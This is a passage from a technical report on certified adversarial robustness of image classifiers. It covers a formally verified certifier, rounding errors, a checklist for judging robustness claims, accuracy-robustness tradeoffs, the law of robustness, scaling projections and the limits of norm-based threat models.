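Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, no change of size ε to any input that produces those scores can alter the prediction. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm.

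The program first uses Gram iteration to compute a slope bound for the difference between each pair of class scores. It works with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. The fractions would grow unmanageably long, so after each iteration the program cuts them to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method that never underestimates them. Certifying one prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds.

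| Data | Clean accuracy | Radius | Time to compute the bounds | CRA, verified | CRA, GloRo's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | 95.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | 36.17% |

On these networks, which nobody had manipulated, the two programs give nearly the same results, so the faults probably had little effect on honestly reported results. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for networks used where safety is critical. On the digits, the verified program certified 95.74% of predictions, whether correct or not, and attacks failed to change 97.46%. So at most 1.72% of the predictions were robust but uncertified.

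The main limitation is that the certifier accepts only dense ReLU networks without constant terms. Its CIFAR-10 network has less than half the CRA of the best convolutional networks at that radius.

### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof rules out rounding errors in the certifier but assumes the classifier computes with exact numbers. Tobler and colleagues do not solve this problem, but they cite 2024 work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein on attacks that exploit rounding against certified classifiers. Murray's 2026 method solves it for networks of dense layers by adding a separate allowance for rounding.

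The rounding error in the certified radius depends on the number format. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network produces the scores 1.1 and 0.6. In a 32-bit format, rounding the scores changes the radius by less than a ten-millionth. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so rounding the scores can change the margin by up to 0.006 and the radius by up to 0.004, about 3% of the common test radius of 36/255. Rounding in the earlier layers adds further error.

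Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt because whether its slope bound is valid depends on the arithmetic used in both its low-precision training and the final certification. A user can reduce the risk by recomputing upper bounds on the norms of the trained weights and running the network in a more precise format during certification. Neither step replaces a proof, but both are quick compared with training.

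### Checking a claim of robustness

Someone who reads that a classifier is robust can check the following points.

For any claim:

- It states the norm and ε, and they match the changes that an attacker could really make.
- It says whether the figure is accuracy under attack or CRA.
- It reports margins along with slopes or gradients, since a small gradient alone proves nothing.

For accuracy under attack:

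- The testers used AutoAttack or something comparable, and counted an image as robust only if it survived every attack.
- More steps make almost no difference, and accuracy reaches zero as ε grows.
- Attacks through other networks, and attacks without gradients, do no better than direct gradient attacks.
- If the defence rounds, randomises or cleans its inputs, the attack takes this into account.
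- Somebody other than the inventors has tried to break it.

For certificates:

- The slope bound comes from above, not from sampling or from power iteration stopped early.
- The certifier gives a radius of zero when the two highest scores are equal.
- The user has recomputed the bound if the network came from a stranger.
- The claim accounts for rounding, especially in a 16-bit format.
- Attacks within the certified radius never succeed. A single success proves that the certifier, or the theory behind it, is wrong. With randomized smoothing, a few failures are possible, at a rate the method states in advance.

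## What a bounded slope costs

Networks with a bounded slope and adversarially trained networks both classify ordinary images less accurately than unrestricted networks do. For standard image collections, an accurate classifier with a gentle slope seems to exist, but learning it takes much more data, and perhaps a much larger network, than learning an ordinary one. Some researchers have concluded that accuracy and robustness are opposing goals, but the evidence from these collections mostly suggests otherwise.

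### How far apart the classes are

Accuracy would have to fall if an allowed change could turn an image of one class into an image of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label.

| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
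|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every image can have a safe zone of radius ε if the classes are more than 2ε apart. All four datasets meet this condition, except for a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

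Yang and colleagues also proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. The classifier gives each class a score, which is the input's distance from the nearest member of that class divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. A cat picture then has a cat score of 0 and other scores of at least 2. Moving the picture by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so cat still has the lowest score. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual ε.

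Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had made a similar argument for other norms. In L2 distance, 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A classifier could in principle certify them at a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the common test radius of 36/255.

Neither argument gives a way to find such a classifier. Its scores depend on the distance to the nearest possible cat picture, and a training set contains only a few thousand cat pictures. Huster and colleagues expected a version built from the training images alone to generalise poorly.

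### The loss can make a bounded network look weak

Rescaling any network's scores to a slope of 1 leaves its decisions unchanged, so Béthune, Boissin and colleagues conclude in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can be as accurate as any others. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels.

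They attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the loss. Suppose two images of different classes are 0.2 apart, and a single score should be positive for one and negative for the other. A 1-Lipschitz network can give them scores of 0.1 and −0.1. The cross-entropy of each is then 0.644, compared with 0.693 for a random guess, so separating the images barely reduces the loss. If the scores are first multiplied by 100 (equivalent to dividing by a temperature of 0.01), the loss is 0.00005 for a correct score and 10 for the opposite score, so separating the images reduces the loss much more. With a suitable multiplier, a small 1-Lipschitz network without residual layers reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

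Allowing a larger Lipschitz constant without changing the loss function has much the same effect as multiplying the classifier's outputs, which may explain some of the reported drops in performance. In *LiST* (2026), a 1-Lipschitz network was much less accurate than a 32-Lipschitz one. *LipSSD* (2026) bounds the slope of an object detector. Scaling up the outputs of its layers improved performance but increased the constant. Neither result shows that good decisions require a steep function.

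*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that the architecture isn't what limits clean accuracy. Depending on the loss function, the same 1-Lipschitz design reached either 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 61.7% certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a radius of 36/255, but no setting achieved both.

A real conflict between clean accuracy and CRA arises where classes are too close together for the chosen radius. Suppose nine cat pictures are all 0.2 from one dog picture and at least 1 from every other dog. A classifier that gets all ten right can't certify any of the cats beyond 0.2, so at a test radius of 0.28 its CRA is zero. If it calls the dog a cat, it can certify the nine cats at 0.28, and both its clean accuracy and its CRA are 90%. Béthune and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, a classifier trained only to maximise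 the average certified margin, counting errors as negative, can be wrong almost half the time even if the classes don't overlap. On CIFAR-10, however, the measured distances suggest that few images force such a choice at the usual radii.

### Fitting the training images is no longer the obstacle

In 2018, networks with bounded slopes had trouble fitting their data. Huster and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to classify handwritten digits, penalising the product of its layer norms. Increasing the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but further increases only reduced accuracy on both training and test images.

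They traced this to a limit on how much such a network can bend. If a ReLU network's L-infinity layer norms multiply to k, then along any line through the input space, the absolute changes in slope plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends total at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 at the corner and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag with ten corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 22, so k must be at least 11. The certificate would then be at least 11 times too small, even though the function is never steeper than 1. Sorting activations and suitable residual layers avoid this problem.

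With such layers, Prach and Lampert fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even when they required a certified radius of 1. Training took 3,000 epochs without the usual random crops and flips, and the networks did far worse on test images. This reverses the finding in their 2023 paper on zigzag activations that fitting was harder than generalising. They add that the networks have enough capacity for the current training set, but that a much larger one would probably need larger networks.

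Adversarial training shows the same pattern. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images from CIFAR-10 but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, helped some methods. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly penalises changes in the output, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

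### Why robust learning needs more data

Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which an accurate classifier is trivial to learn but a robust one is practically impossible to learn. Each input has many features that are either 1 or −1, plus one tiny feature whose sign always equals the label. The large features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with one entry for every combination of their values.

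A classifier that uses only the tiny feature is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier must instead use the table that gives the label for each combination of large features. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can do no better than chance on the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

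CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert trained networks on selected principal components of its images. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

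The directions with little variance contain much of the information that generalises, but a small perturbation can overwrite that information. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 components and those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, while a robust one reached only 35% robust accuracy.

More data does help. In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training data added about five percentage points of CRA at 36/255. The gain can't continue at that rate, because CRA follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. In the BRONet results described earlier, four million generated images were added to the original 50,000. That is more than six doublings, which would have added over 30 points at the earlier rate, but the gain was under eight. Part of the shortfall may be because generated images are less useful than real ones.

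### The law of robustness

A small network may be unable to fit noisy data smoothly, however it is trained. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d features each. The inputs have a length of about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1 and are partly random, so even the best possible prediction has some average squared error, called the noise level. If a function with p adjustable parameters fits the training labels with an error clearly below that level, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, of order at least

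√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the formula gives these values if we ignore constants and logarithms:

| Parameters | Minimum Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| p = n = 50,000 | √d ≈ 55 |
| p = 100n = 5 million | 5.5 |
| p = nd = 154 million | 1 |

A function with about as many parameters as examples can generally memorise the labels. But a function with a slope of 55 can go from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.036, less than 4% of the input's length. Memorising the labels smoothly takes d times as many parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions.

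The proof starts with one function of slope L, chosen before anyone sees the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a limited slope takes almost the same value at nearly every input, a property called isoperimetry. To fit random labels of 1 and −1, the function must take values far from that typical value at a large share of the training points. This has probability roughly e^(−d/L²) for one point and e^(−nd/L²) for all n. A family with p parameters contains about e^p different functions at any useful precision. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

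Bubeck and Sellke also show that roughly nd parameters are enough. Random points in many dimensions are far apart, so one can put a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. Describing these bumps means storing the inputs and labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers.

The law depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs follow a distribution with isoperimetry, or a mixture of such distributions.
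- The parameters have a limited size, and small changes to them change the function only slightly. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.
- The labels are noisy, and training fits the noise. Stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the conclusion.

For real images, d should probably be the number of ways the images vary, which is far smaller than the number of pixels. With 15 to 150 such dimensions for handwritten digits, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

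Bubeck and Sellke suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, though they call the whole comparison highly speculative. They counted 14 million images, but the standard 1,000-class training set has about 1.3 million, which would reduce the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, would be in that range, yet it certifies only 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.

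### Refinements and objections

Later work has extended the law in some ways and weakened it in others. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the weights for two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. In such a network, two corners in different places can't cancel each other out, so the slope of the whole function limits how sharp each corner can be, however large the original weights are.

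The factor d is less certain. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs and proves a minimum slope of only √(n/p), which allows a gentle slope with about n parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the full law for some distributions with heavier tails, but only if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times n. For larger p, the proven minimum falls to roughly n√d/p. For CIFAR-10's dimensions, this weaker minimum would lower the number of parameters needed for a slope of 1 from 154 million to about 2.8 million. Nobody knows which version of the law best describes photographs.

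*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces a classifier's Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary, because the constant depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. The paper proves a similar law for finite families of classifiers under isoperimetry. A classifier with about n parameters that fits noisy labels has an average distance of order 1/√d at most, and keeping that distance from shrinking as d grows takes about nd parameters. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable.

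A large network may still have a steep slope. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies two simplified types of network. In the first, the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the second layer. This network's sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of examples, however many parameters it has. The other type is a linear approximation of a two-layer network, and with certain symmetric activations its slope is the minimum that the universal law allows.

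A gentle slope doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data either. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a short calculation. Suppose the labels are random, so that no function can have an average squared error below 1 on new data. If a function with slope 1 has a training error of 0.25, perturbations of 0.1 can raise that error to at most (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.36. The function looks robust on its training data, but its error on new data is still at least 1 because it has only memorised noise.

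### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that convolutional networks are fragile even before training. The network they study has random weights and sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step on the input flips that sign. For typical inputs, the length of the step is the input's length divided by √d, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is about 1.8%.

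Daniely and Mehalel show that each layer of these networks stretches its input by at most a constant factor, so the slope isn't especially large. The networks are fragile because the margin stays around 1 while the length of the input grows with √d. A random linear classifier is fragile for the same reason.

The theorem covers only random networks, not trained ones. Training changes the weights and can widen the margins, as the methods in this report try to do. A random network also hasn't learned a task, so the theorem can't show how much accuracy a bounded slope sacrifices. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from one layer to the next, and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

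### The projected cost of robust accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much adversarial training could improve with more resources. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. Their best network used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million generated images. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity size of 8/255, three percentage points above the previous best.

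The formulas predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's best network used, or an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics cards.

The projection spans nine orders of magnitude, so it is very uncertain, and it assumes the training methods of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves matched the previous best result with 20% less computation by balancing model size and data better. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 methods won't be enough, but it doesn't limit what a different method could achieve.

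### When a classifier is too flat

Part of the missing 10% may come from the altered images rather than the network. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network. They estimate that people would also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the participants. A classifier that still labelled it "horse" would count as robust, even though that label no longer fit the image.

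This finding also weakens the argument from class separation. The nearest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.212 apart, yet a change of 0.031 or less seems to move some images out of their class. The distance to the nearest differently labelled image in a collection is therefore only an upper limit on how far a class extends. Yang and colleagues' construction would keep the original label up to 0.106, which is too far for some images.

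Florian Tramèr and others studied this opposite error in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small changes to images that altered the correct class according to human labellers. Classifiers with certified robustness kept their old answers, as their certificates guaranteed, but those answers were now wrong.

Using one radius for all inputs makes this error hard to avoid. Suppose the closest pictures of a 1 and a 7 differ by one short stroke and are 2 apart in L2, while every 0 is at least 8 from both. A radius of 1.5 keeps the regions around the 0s separate from the other two, but the regions around the 1 and the 7 overlap. No classifier can label both of those regions correctly throughout, and training may produce one that ignores the stroke and labels both pictures 1. The regions also overlap for real digits at an L-infinity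 radius of 0.4, because the closest training images of different classes are only 0.737 apart.

Separate radii for each class would remove the conflict. The radii of any two classes must add up to no more than the distance between them, so the 1s and 7s could have a radius of 1 and the 0s a radius of up to 7. Radii for individual inputs are more flexible. A 7 with a long crossbar may be 4 from the nearest 1 and could then have a radius of 2, while an ambiguous 7 keeps a radius of 1. One could set individual radii in a bounded network by requiring a different margin for each training image.

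Choosing the radii is difficult. Distances between training images give only an upper limit, and asking people where each image changes class would take a lot of labelling. A smaller radius also leaves the classifier unprotected against larger changes, which an attacker can exploit, so it makes sense only where those changes could alter the correct answer.

### Changes that a norm doesn't capture

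A norm measures how much the pixel values change, which can differ greatly from how much the picture seems to change. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 hardly affects what a person sees, but the change has an L2 size of 5.5, which is 39 times the common test radius of 36/255. Its L-infinity size is 0.1, more than three times 8/255.

Small movements of a picture also produce large L2 distances. If a picture contains a vertical edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 96 colour values from one extreme to the other, a distance of 9.8. Rotating the picture by five degrees moves the pixels near its border by more than one pixel. A certificate with a radius of 0.14, or even 1, therefore gives no assurance about slight rotations or new lighting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that norm-limited changes are only a small part of possible attacks, and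 that driving a car requires much broader robustness.

Unfamiliar objects are a different problem from perturbed inputs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has to give a photograph of a bicycle one of its ten labels, none of which is correct. If one score is well ahead of the others, the wrong label has a large certified radius.
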